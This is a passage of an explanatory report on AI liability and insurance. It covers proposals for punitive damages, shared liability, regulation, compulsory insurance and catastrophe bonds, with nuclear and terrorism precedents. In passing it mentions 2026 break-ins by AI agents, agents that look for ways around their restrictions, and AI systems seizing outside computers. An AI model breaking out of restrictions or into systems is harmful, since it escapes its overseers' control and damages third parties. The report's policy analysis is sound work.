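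Members of Congress have proposed changes that would expand and limit AI developers' liability. In September, senators were negotiating a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, allow the government to block unsafe models, and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). A House Democrat's October draft would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* (Grande, 2026). After Democrats won both chambers in November, an association of business leaders included AI liability rules among its demands, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

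Overriding state law could matter a great deal, because nearly all liability for accidents is state law. One House proposal would suspend, for three years, state rules on how developers build models. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that it would leave general privacy, consumer protection and civil rights statutes in place. Negligence law comes mostly from court decisions rather than statutes, so the proposal's effect on liability would depend heavily on whether the final wording protected it.

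The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software, including AI, as a product and makes the manufacturer pay for harm from a defect whether or not it was careless. If a case is too technically complex for the victim to prove, the court can presume that the product was defective or that it caused the harm. The new directive also removes the option countries had to cap a manufacturer's total liability for one defect at €70 million or more. It applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026.

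Only individuals can claim under the EU's Product Liability Directive, and only for death, injury, damaged private property or lost personal data, so a shop that lost a week's sales would get nothing. A separate AI Liability Directive would have made negligence claims easier to prove, but the EU abandoned it in early 2025.

### Charging for the disaster in advance

*Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) proposes collecting damages for a catastrophe before it happens, from companies that have smaller accidents. If an accident revealed a risk of a much larger one that the company could never pay for, the court would add punitive damages for that risk.

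In the example, the company would pay $1.5 trillion of the $5 trillion loss, leaving $3.5 trillion unpaid. With a 1% yearly chance of the catastrophe, the expected unpaid loss is $35 billion a year. Suppose the same carelessness also causes five small accidents a year. If courts added $7 billion in punitive damages for each one, the company would pay the missing $35 billion. If the $20 billion precaution also cut the small accidents from five a year to one, it would save the company $28 billion in punitive damages on top of the original $12 billion. The total of $40 billion equals the precaution's value to society and exceeds its cost, so the company would take it.

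Weil would combine this with strict liability. American courts already impose strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives, that remain very risky even when everyone is careful. The activity must also be uncommon. A developer could argue that AI fails this requirement because hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, but very few companies train the most advanced models.

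The punitive damages would need bigger changes in the law. Courts award them only for malicious or reckless behaviour, and have not based them on harm that never happened. Weil therefore thinks legislatures are more likely than courts to make the change. But legislatures cannot remove the limits that come from the Constitution. The Supreme Court held in 2003 that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the compensation, and in 2007 that juries may not punish a company for harming people outside the case. If each small accident did $100 million of harm, a court that kept to nine times the compensation could add only $900 million. The precaution would then save the company $3.6 billion in punitive damages, or $15.6 billion in all, so the company would still refuse to spend $20 billion on it.

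The rule could also make companies worse at noticing danger. Suppose the company could spend $1 billion to prevent all five small accidents without making the disaster any less likely. It would save $35 billion in punitive damages, but the 1% chance of a $5 trillion loss would remain, and nobody would get the warnings that the small accidents would have provided.

Weil accepts that this is a problem and argues that the size of the award should depend heavily on how closely the two risks are correlated. The award should be large if the cheapest way to prevent the small accident would also make the disaster much less likely. If it would not make the disaster any less likely, there should be no extra damages, and the company would gain nothing from the cosmetic repair.

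This would work if courts could tell the two cases apart, but even the people who have studied the 2026 break-ins most closely disagree about how much can be learned from them about larger failures. The reply also covers only companies that prevent small accidents, not companies that hide them. California already alleges that OpenAI kept most of its cases private, and a company that expected to pay $7 billion for each one would have much more reason to hide them.

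Weil also concedes that his rule would do little if large accidents came without smaller ones, or if developers expected this pattern. He relies on compulsory insurance for developers that underestimate the danger in this way.

### Making rivals pay

In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, Friedman (2025) proposes that if a developer causes a catastrophe and cannot pay all the damages, the other leading developers should have to pay the rest. The size of the damages would not change. American states already do something similar with insurance companies, which help cover the unpaid claims of an insurer that fails.

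Suppose there are five developers worth $1.5 trillion each. If one caused the $5 trillion loss, the other four would owe $875 billion each. Its precaution would therefore save each of them $7 billion a year, or $28 billion in total. But the developer taking the precaution would still save only $12 billion, because its own losses would be no larger than before. The others would have to persuade it, perhaps by contributing the remaining $8 billion of the cost. No rival would contribute that much alone to save $7 billion, but all four would gain if they split it.

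Friedman expects developers to reach such agreements. They might share safety tools, accept outside audits, or set up a joint insurance fund that charged careless members more, as large American law firms have done. He suggests exempting developers from competition law so they could cooperate without fear of prosecution.

Friedman also considers whether companies would take less care if they knew their rivals would help to pay. The simplest safeguard is to make the company at fault exhaust its own money first. He isn't sure this is wise, because a failing developer might be close to an important safety discovery, and a less scrupulous company might hire its staff or buy its models. The rivals could instead start paying earlier and treat the money as a loan. He adds that any carelessness would at least give the rivals more reason to watch one another.

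To do that they would need to see inside one another's companies, and AI developers don't let even their chosen reviewers see everything. How each company's share is set also matters. Friedman suggests estimating a company's riskiness from its computing power, the size of its models and its AI revenue. These measure the company's size rather than how careful it is, so the developer that spent $20 billion on the precaution would owe as much as one of the same size that hadn't.

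The four rivals might not have the money either. If each had as much cash as Anthropic, they would have about $530 billion towards a bill of $3.5 trillion, and would have to raise the rest by selling shares or borrowing just after an AI disaster. Investors sold shares in other nuclear utilities after Three Mile Island, and they might well sell shares in AI companies too. A developer based abroad might refuse to pay at all.

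Friedman acknowledges that his scheme depends on the ordinary law of liability. If courts rarely hold the first company responsible, the others will rarely have any liability to share.

### Rules before harm

Shavell compared lawsuits with safety rules in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). Lawsuits work better when companies know more than the government about the risks and how to reduce them. Rules work better when companies could not pay for the harm or would probably escape being sued. AI developers know far more about their models than regulators do, but they also meet both conditions that favour rules.

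A regulator can fine a company for leaving out the precaution before any accident happens, and the fine can be far less than $5 trillion. The company in the example needs only another $8 billion a year of incentive to take the precaution, so a fine of more than $8 billion would be enough if the regulator always detected the omission. If it detected the omission half the time, the fine would have to exceed $16 billion. A company that wrongly believed the accident was impossible would leave the precaution out until the expected fine reached the full $20 billion, but the regulator would not have to convince it of the danger.

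Existing fines are much too small for this. California's $1 million fine is trivial, and the European Union can fine makers of general-purpose AI models at most 3% of their worldwide yearly revenue. Anthropic took in $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026, and 3% of that is about $1 billion. Keeping a model off the market would be a far stronger threat, since Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter alone was $16.96 billion, though its older models would keep earning money during a delay.

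Regulators have to know what to ask for, and their rules may go out of date. Friedman warns that a rule for models above a certain size will miss smaller ones that become just as dangerous. The FRONTIER Act, the main House bill on catastrophic risk, would apply to models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). A Utah bill with the same threshold failed this year after the White House opposed it.

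Rules can avoid some of this by requiring developers to look for dangers and report them, without prescribing the remedy. The FRONTIER Act would make developers write plans for severe risks, report incidents and submit to independent verification. Illinois has already enacted a law requiring outside audits, which OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed (Zimmermann 2026, *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*). Such rules would also make lawsuits work better. A developer's safety plan could help a court decide what reasonable care required, and a duty to report small accidents, with heavy penalties for hiding them, would address the worst weakness in Weil's proposal. SB 3444 would instead weaken lawsuits by protecting developers from them in exchange for publishing reports.

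The 2026 break-ins happened in testing, in training or in another company's experiment. A regulator with power only over the release of new models could not have stopped those in testing and training, because they happened before release. Lau and colleagues describe a revision of the FRONTIER Act that would add audits for AI systems that help build their successors, so some of the work before release would be inspected.

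## Whether insurers and investors will carry the risk

A law can also require AI developers to buy insurance, so that an outside company loses money if they are careless.

Suppose a developer has a 1% yearly chance of causing a $2 billion accident, and a precaution costing $5 million a year would halve that chance. An insurer covering the accident would expect to pay out $20 million a year, so it would have to charge at least that much. If the developer took the precaution, the insurer could charge $10 million a year less, saving the developer $5 million a year after the cost of the precaution. These premiums would be the same even if the developer privately thought the accident was impossible.

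This works only if the insurer can tell whether the developer took the precaution. If it can't, it will charge careful and careless developers the same premium, and an insured developer can save $5 million by dropping the precaution. Taking less care because someone else will bear the loss is called moral hazard. Insurers try to limit it by making customers pay part of each loss, inspecting them, and refusing to pay those who broke the policy's conditions.

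Insurance can make people more careful when the insurer can see the risk. Until the mid-1990s, a public fund in Michigan paid to clean up leaks from underground petrol tanks, but after that tank owners had to rely on private insurance. Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White (2011) found in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* that the switch cut leaks by more than 20%, because insurers gave owners a financial reason to close or replace leak-prone tanks. But an insurer can check a tank's age far more easily than a language model's behaviour.

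### Correlated losses and unknown odds

A premium also has to cover the insurer's cost of holding reserves for bad years, and that cost can be much higher than the expected loss.

Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies, each with a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of a $2 billion claim. The expected loss is $2 million per policy. If the claims are independent, the chance of more than five in a year is about 1 in 1,700, so the insurer is fairly safe with $10 billion in reserve, or $10 million per policy. If investors want 8% a year for putting that money at risk, their return adds $0.8 million to each premium, for a total of $2.8 million.

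Now suppose that all 1,000 customers rely on the same AI model, and that their losses all come in the same year or not at all. The expected loss is still $2 million per policy, but once in 1,000 years the insurer would owe $2 trillion. To be as safe as before, it would need to hold that full amount in reserve. That is $2 billion per policy, which would cost $160 million a year and bring the premium to 81 times the expected loss. Trout puts the spare funds of all American property and casualty insurers at about $1.1 trillion, so they could not provide the reserve even if customers were willing to pay for it.

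Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said the industry could handle a single $400 million loss but not 1,000 or 10,000 claims at once from one AI provider's mistake, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*. At $400 million each, 1,000 claims would total $400 billion. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) report in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that three companies' models account for more than 80% of deployments. Many of them work for insurers or brokers and want the industry to sell much more AI cover, but they advise insurers to exclude, for now, losses from an AI provider's failure.

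Insurers also have to guess the odds. If estimates for a $2 billion accident range from 1 in 1,000 a year to 1 in 50, the expected loss ranges from $2 million to $40 million a year. An insurer that charges too little may go bankrupt, while one that charges too much will lose its safest customers first, because they need cover least. With most new risks, insurers sell small policies and learn from the claims, but the first claim for a catastrophe might ruin them. Trout and colleagues add that AI is changing too quickly for old claims to be a good guide.

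### Which AI losses are insurable

In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) judged AI losses against six conditions that insurers traditionally look for, and reached very different conclusions about two kinds of loss.

| Condition | A model gives false information | A widely used model fails everywhere at once |
|---|---|---|
| Losses happen by chance | Met | Met |
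| Insurers can estimate how likely and how large losses are | Met | Partly met |
| Losses are independent of one another | Met | Not met |
| The largest possible loss has a limit | Met | Not met |
| Insurers and customers can agree on a premium | Met | Not met |
| Customers don't cause the loss deliberately or through moral hazard | Met | Met |

Leung and colleagues surveyed 26 insurance products and exclusions and found no public offer to cover a failure that hits many policyholders at once. They worked from public material such as product pages, filings and press reports, so they could not check what the insurers would pay.

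Insurers can deal with the third and fourth conditions by capping what they owe. An insurer that sells 1,000 policies with a limit of $1 million each cannot lose more than $1 billion, even if every customer claims on the same day. The customers and the people they harmed bear any losses above those limits.

The CrowdStrike outage of 2024 cost insurers between $400 million and $1.5 billion, according to estimates that Trout cites, and early reports suggested that premiums hardly rose. Leung and colleagues say that the correlation problem would look smaller than they fear if an AI provider's failure caused widespread losses without disrupting the insurance market. CrowdStrike's faulty update was not an AI failure, but it was a similar event. However, the market avoided disruption partly because insurers had covered only a small part of the damage.

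### What insurers offer now

Many American insurers use standard forms written by the Insurance Services Office, part of the data company Verisk. Since January 2026 they have been able to add optional exclusions for generative AI to the general liability policies that most businesses buy. According to an article in the National Law Review, one form excludes injuries, property damage and harms such as defamation, another excludes only harms such as defamation, and a third applies to products and completed work. All three use the phrase "arising out of" or similar wording, so an insurer might refuse to pay even if AI was only one of several causes, according to another National Law Review article.

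AIG, Great American and WR Berkley asked American regulators in 2025 to let them exclude AI risks. WR Berkley's proposed exclusion would cover any use of AI. A filing lets an insurer use an exclusion but doesn't require it to. AIG told the *Wall Street Journal* that it adopts the standard forms automatically, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, and both AIG and Chubb can use the exclusions if they choose. By mid-2026 insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies in 49 states, as Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* reports. The option spread quickly, but the figure doesn't measure how many customers have lost cover.

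Marsh, the largest insurance broker, objected in a letter to insurers that exclusions would increase disputes, and said it would advise clients to seek coverage elsewhere.

Other insurers sell cover designed for AI. Munich Re offers up to $50 million in cover for errors by AI models. Leung and colleagues list a policy of up to $50 million from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), where Trout works, and one of up to $25 million from Armilla. Cowbell will start selling a policy to smaller businesses that use AI agents on 1 January 2027, according to National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks*. Some policies cover a model only for its declared purpose, according to Bloomberg Law, which might not help much when an agent does something nobody intended.

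Insurers may cover AI losses unintentionally, through older policies that neither include nor exclude AI. This "silent" cover accounts for more than 90% of insurers' AI exposure, according to an estimate that Hindustan Times attributes to Aon and PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026) attributes to AIUC. These are probably the same estimate, because Aon employees contributed to AIUC's report. AIUC sells AI cover and Aon earns money by arranging it, and nobody without a stake in the market seems to have checked the figure. PYMNTS notes that some people in the industry think such warnings are overblown and meant to sell new policies.

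Silent cover can leave the victim's insurer paying for an accident the developer caused. Stewarts' *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026) considers an attack like the one on Hugging Face. The victim's cyber policy would probably pay, because these policies usually cover unauthorised access whoever or whatever is responsible. The developer's policies might not, since its cyber policy may cover only failures of its own systems, and liability policies usually require someone to allege that the policyholder did something wrong. Unless the victim's insurer recovers the money from the developer, a careless developer's accident would raise its victims' premiums.

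The shortage of cover for the developers themselves is easier to show. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the largest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover but that it "doesn't exist on planet Earth". He has a commercial interest in saying so, but so far his customers agree with him. Anthropic's prospectus warned that no single insurer, and possibly not the whole industry, "may have sufficient capacity or expertise" to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to the National Law Review. The warning also protects Anthropic from lawsuits by investors, but it is consistent with the small limits on policies now for sale and with OpenAI's cover of about $300 million in 2025.

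### The case for compulsory insurance

Trout argues that insurance can reduce harm most where other incentives are weakest, which for AI means catastrophic accidents that hurt third parties. He adds that developers may skimp on safety research because rivals would share the benefits, and that developers' founders may be too optimistic. An insurer that covered all the leading developers would gain from research that made any of them safer. American car insurers already jointly fund an institute that crash-tests cars.

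He expects a badly designed law to waste this opportunity. If every business using AI had to buy $100 million of cover for a long list of harms, insurers would compete to sell cheap policies and wait to see what happened. He would apply the law only to the few developers of the most advanced models and only to named catastrophes. These developers would have to buy about $2 billion of cover or more, without the usual exclusions for attacks on infrastructure and biological weapons.

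Developers also could not buy the cover from an insurer they own. Large companies often set up such insurers, known as captives, to meet legal requirements. But when a company pays premiums to its own subsidiary, nobody outside the company has money at stake or a reason to inspect it.

No insurer would voluntarily cover catastrophic AI failures, so Trout would have the government push developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. A mutual returns its profits to its members, who have a reason to watch one another. If the developers couldn't agree, the government would make the insurance industry form a joint pool, which would probably charge more.

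The price would be high for insurance, but the largest developers could easily pay it. With only a handful of customers, an insurer might have to keep almost the full $2 billion in reserve for each one. Holding that money at 8% a year would cost $160 million, before any expected loss. Trout's conversations with insurers suggest similar prices for policies of up to a few hundred million dollars, at 6% to 10% of the amount covered, compared with 0.05% to 0.5% for typical cyber insurance. But $160 million is less than 1% of what Anthropic took in during the third quarter of 2026.

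For the same reason, the premium would have little effect on the largest decisions. If the company in the earlier example spent $20 billion a year to cut its yearly chance of causing a $5 trillion loss from 1% to 0.2%, its expected claims on a $2 billion policy would fall by only $16 million a year. Trout accepts that insurers would do little to overcome the limited assets of the biggest developers. His case depends on insurers taking steps to protect their own $2 billion, such as inspecting developers, refusing to cover bad practices and paying for research. If inspections cut the chance of a full claim by half a percentage point, the insurer could spend up to $10 million a year on them for each developer.

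That might be enough to get developers to take cheap precautions they had overlooked, but it wouldn't make them slow down. Trout adds that if courts judge care by industry norms, an insurer that covers every developer could make things worse, because it would pay out less when those norms were low. He therefore prefers strict liability.

### What earlier catastrophes suggest

Trout reviewed four kinds of catastrophe insurance and concluded that insurers price a danger fairly well once they have thought of it, even with little data, but fail badly when they haven't.

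Life insurers had models of epidemics and came through Covid-19 fairly well, but insurers that covered businesses for lost trade had not foreseen long lockdowns. Some of them found that courts would not accept exclusions they had thought were clear. Cyber insurers also had much higher claims in 2020 and 2021, because criminals took advantage of the move to home working.

Before September 2001, American insurers usually included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks that month cost them $32.5 billion. They then withdrew cover or charged far more for it, and the price of each dollar of cover at Chicago's O'Hare airport rose more than 275-fold. Insurers had ignored an earlier warning, as NASA did with its damaged O-rings. Terrorists had bombed the World Trade Center in 1993, and Trout notes that American insurers reacted little to earlier attacks that cost hundreds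 of millions of dollars. He nonetheless treats the 2001 attacks as something that insurers, markets and governments had all failed to imagine.

Trout's evidence on cyber insurance is weaker than it looks. The NotPetya attack of 2017 cost insurers about $3 billion, yet American cyber insurers paid out only 32% of their premiums in claims that year, and Trout infers that they had priced such attacks successfully. But much of the loss fell on insurers that had not priced it at all. The drug company Merck, for example, claimed $1.4 billion under its property insurance. Policies that neither explicitly cover nor exclude AI losses could lead to the same result.

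Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff have studied cyber insurance and doubt that it is a good model for AI safety. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), they argue that insurers will struggle to price one AI company's risk relative to another's. Cyber insurers rely heavily on a customer's size and industry, which reveal little about how careful the customer is.

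Cyber insurers also have trouble learning what went wrong in a breach. Schwarcz, Wolff and Daniel Woods found in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2022) that lawyers often run the investigation and may tell the experts not to write a final report, because the victims' lawyers could demand to see it. An AI developer facing lawsuits over break-ins by its agents would have the same reason not to write down its findings.

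Trout replies that insurers don't need exact prices to be useful. Cyber insurers often refuse to cover a business that lets staff log in with only a password, and an AI insurer could set similar conditions. Trout also argues that even a premium based on size makes a risky activity more expensive, so companies should do less of it. The argument for conditions is stronger, because a $160 million premium would hardly persuade a company with billions in revenue to release fewer models. Conditions work best, though, when the insurer knows which precaution matters. Insurers know that extra login checks stop many break-ins, but they don't yet have an equivalent for an agent that looks for ways around its restrictions.

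The most encouraging precedent is nuclear power, where insurers with money at stake took the danger more seriously than the government did. American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurers, employs nuclear engineers, inspects each plant and charges more for those that do badly. Its ratings tend to agree with the government regulator's. A 1981 study found that its premiums implied about one serious accident in every 400 years of reactor operation. The official estimate was one in 20,000, and later evidence favoured the insurers. The comparison probably makes the insurers look better at judging the risk than they were, since premiums normally include a charge for uncertainty as well as the expected loss, and the study came out two years after Three Mile Island.

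### How the United States insures nuclear plants

In the 1950s, electricity companies would not build reactors without insurance, and insurers would not sell enough coverage. Congress responded by passing the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, and in 2024 extended it to 2065.

Each US nuclear plant has to buy the largest amount of liability cover that private insurers offer, which has been $500 million since 2024. If an accident costs more, every US reactor owner has to contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, in instalments of no more than about $25 million a year. About 95 reactors take part, so the industry could add nearly $16 billion, for a total of about $16.3 billion. The owners owe nothing above that, and the law commits Congress to deciding how to compensate the remaining victims.

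The reactor's operator pays even if a supplier caused the accident, so victims know whom to sue. After a severe release of radiation, victims do not have to prove that anyone was careless. Insurers paid about $71 million after Three Mile Island, and the nuclear industry has never had to contribute to the second layer of coverage.

The second layer is close to what Friedman proposes for AI. Its instalments are small enough for owners to pay even when investors have turned against the industry, which solves one of the problems with his version. But five AI developers each paying $25 million a year would need 128 years to raise $16 billion.

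The cap on total liability is also a subsidy. Japan's government estimates that the 2011 Fukushima accident will cost more than ¥23 trillion, or roughly $150 billion, about nine times what the American scheme would collect. Economists disagree about how much the cap is worth to a reactor's owner. In 1990, Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell put it at about $22 million a year for each reactor, while the Congressional Budget Office's 2008 figure was about $600,000. Both had to guess the probability of accidents that had never happened in the United States. Valuing a similar cap for AI would require a similar guess.

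Nuclear insurers also work alongside a regulator that can close a plant. Trout wants insurance to supplement government supervision, but his proposal would have to work in a country where no agency yet has comparable power over AI developers.

### Selling the risk to investors

A developer could also get cover from investors through catastrophe bonds, which insurers already use for hurricanes and earthquakes. Under the proposal in AI Frontiers, the developer would set up a separate company to sell the bonds and keep the proceeds in safe assets. The developer would pay the investors interest every year. If a defined AI disaster happened, the separate company would use some or all of the money to pay for the damage, and the investors would lose that amount. The money would already be set aside, so the victims would not depend on the developer's ability to pay.

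The investors would charge for more than the average loss. On natural disasters, they typically earn two to five times the expected loss. AI Frontiers assumes an expected loss of 2% a year and adds four to six times as much again for the risk:

2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14% a year

The total divided by the expected loss, which is the usual measure, gives a multiple of five to seven. The 2% is an assumption with no data behind it. The higher multiple seems reasonable because an AI disaster, unlike a hurricane, might well cause a stock market crash, so investors would lose money when they could least afford it.

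If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the bonds could raise $350 million to $500 million. According to AI Frontiers, the market could reach $3 billion to $5 billion within years, with compulsory cover and growing confidence.

Safer developers would pay less. Independent assessors would score each company's precautions in a Catastrophic Risk Index, similar to a credit rating. But the best possible score would save a developer with $80 million of cover only $3.2 million a year, because it would pay $8 million at 10% instead of $11.2 million at 14%. The developers would also be paying for the bonds that the scores affect, a conflict of interest similar to that of the agencies that rated mortgage securities before 2008. Public scores might still matter more than the interest they save, if customers and regulators took notice of them.

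The hardest part is defining the disaster that investors would cover. If they pay only after a court finds the developer responsible, victims could wait for years. Payment could instead depend on total AI losses across the industry, but then one developer's carelessness would raise costs for all. Paying after a measurable event, such as an AI system taking control of outside computers, would be quick, but the amount might not match the damage. Under that rule, investors could have owed money for the Hugging Face break-in, which did little harm, and nothing for a model that gave thousands of people dangerous medical advice.

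The World Bank sold pandemic bonds in 2017 that would pay out only if an outbreak met set conditions. An Ebola outbreak that began in the Democratic Republic of Congo in 2018 killed more than 2,000 people, but the bonds did not pay out, partly because too few people had died in a second country. Covid-19 met the conditions only at the end of March 2020, almost three weeks after the World Health Organization had called it a pandemic. Poor countries then received about $196 million.

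Leung and colleagues expect AI catastrophe bonds to arrive later than most other private arrangements, because nobody has agreed on what would trigger a payout. AI Frontiers says that if investors refused to buy the bonds, this might show that the danger was greater than developers had admitted. Investors might also refuse only because they did not understand the terms.

### Losses that only governments can cover

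The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, passed after the September 2001 attacks, requires insurers to offer terrorism cover to businesses and commits the American government to sharing the losses. If an attack costs insurers more than $200 million in total, each insurer first pays its own losses up to 20% of its previous year's premiums on the relevant policies. The government then pays 80% of the rest. Once total insured losses reach $100 billion, neither the government nor the insurers owe any more. Congress last extended the scheme in 2019, to the end of 2027, and the government has never had to pay.

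The government charges nothing in advance for this promise, though it can later recover some of the money through a charge on insurance policies. Some people in the industry want a similar promise for AI, according to Hindustan Times. If it were free, developers would have even less reason to prevent the largest accidents. Trout suggests the government charge developers a premium based on their risk and spend the money on safety. The government would have to estimate that risk with no more data than insurers have.

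The amounts available from different sources show how soon a very large loss would reach the government.

| Source of money | Largest amount | Share of a $100 billion loss |
|---|---|---|
| One of today's largest AI policies | $50 million | 0.05% |
| First AI catastrophe bonds (proposed) | $500 million | 0.5% |
| Compulsory cover for one developer (proposed) | $2 billion | 2% |
| Price-Anderson payments after a nuclear accident | About $16.3 billion | 16% |
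| The most that private insurers could cover for one company, according to Trout | About $20 billion | 20% |

Trout and colleagues also use a figure of $100 billion for the direct damage from an AI catastrophe, and warn that the wider economy could lose several trillion dollars if insurers then withdrew cover and businesses stopped using AI.

For losses above roughly $20 billion, victims would depend on the developer's assets and the government. If Anthropic could buy $20 billion of cover and all of its $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments went to victims, they could collect about $150 billion. A small company running someone else's model might have almost nothing beyond its insurance, so victims would have only the government to turn to at a much lower level of losses.

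The government's ability to cover losses is limited too. The $5 trillion cyberattack that Ball imagined would cost nearly as much as all the revenue the United States government collected in its 2025 financial year.
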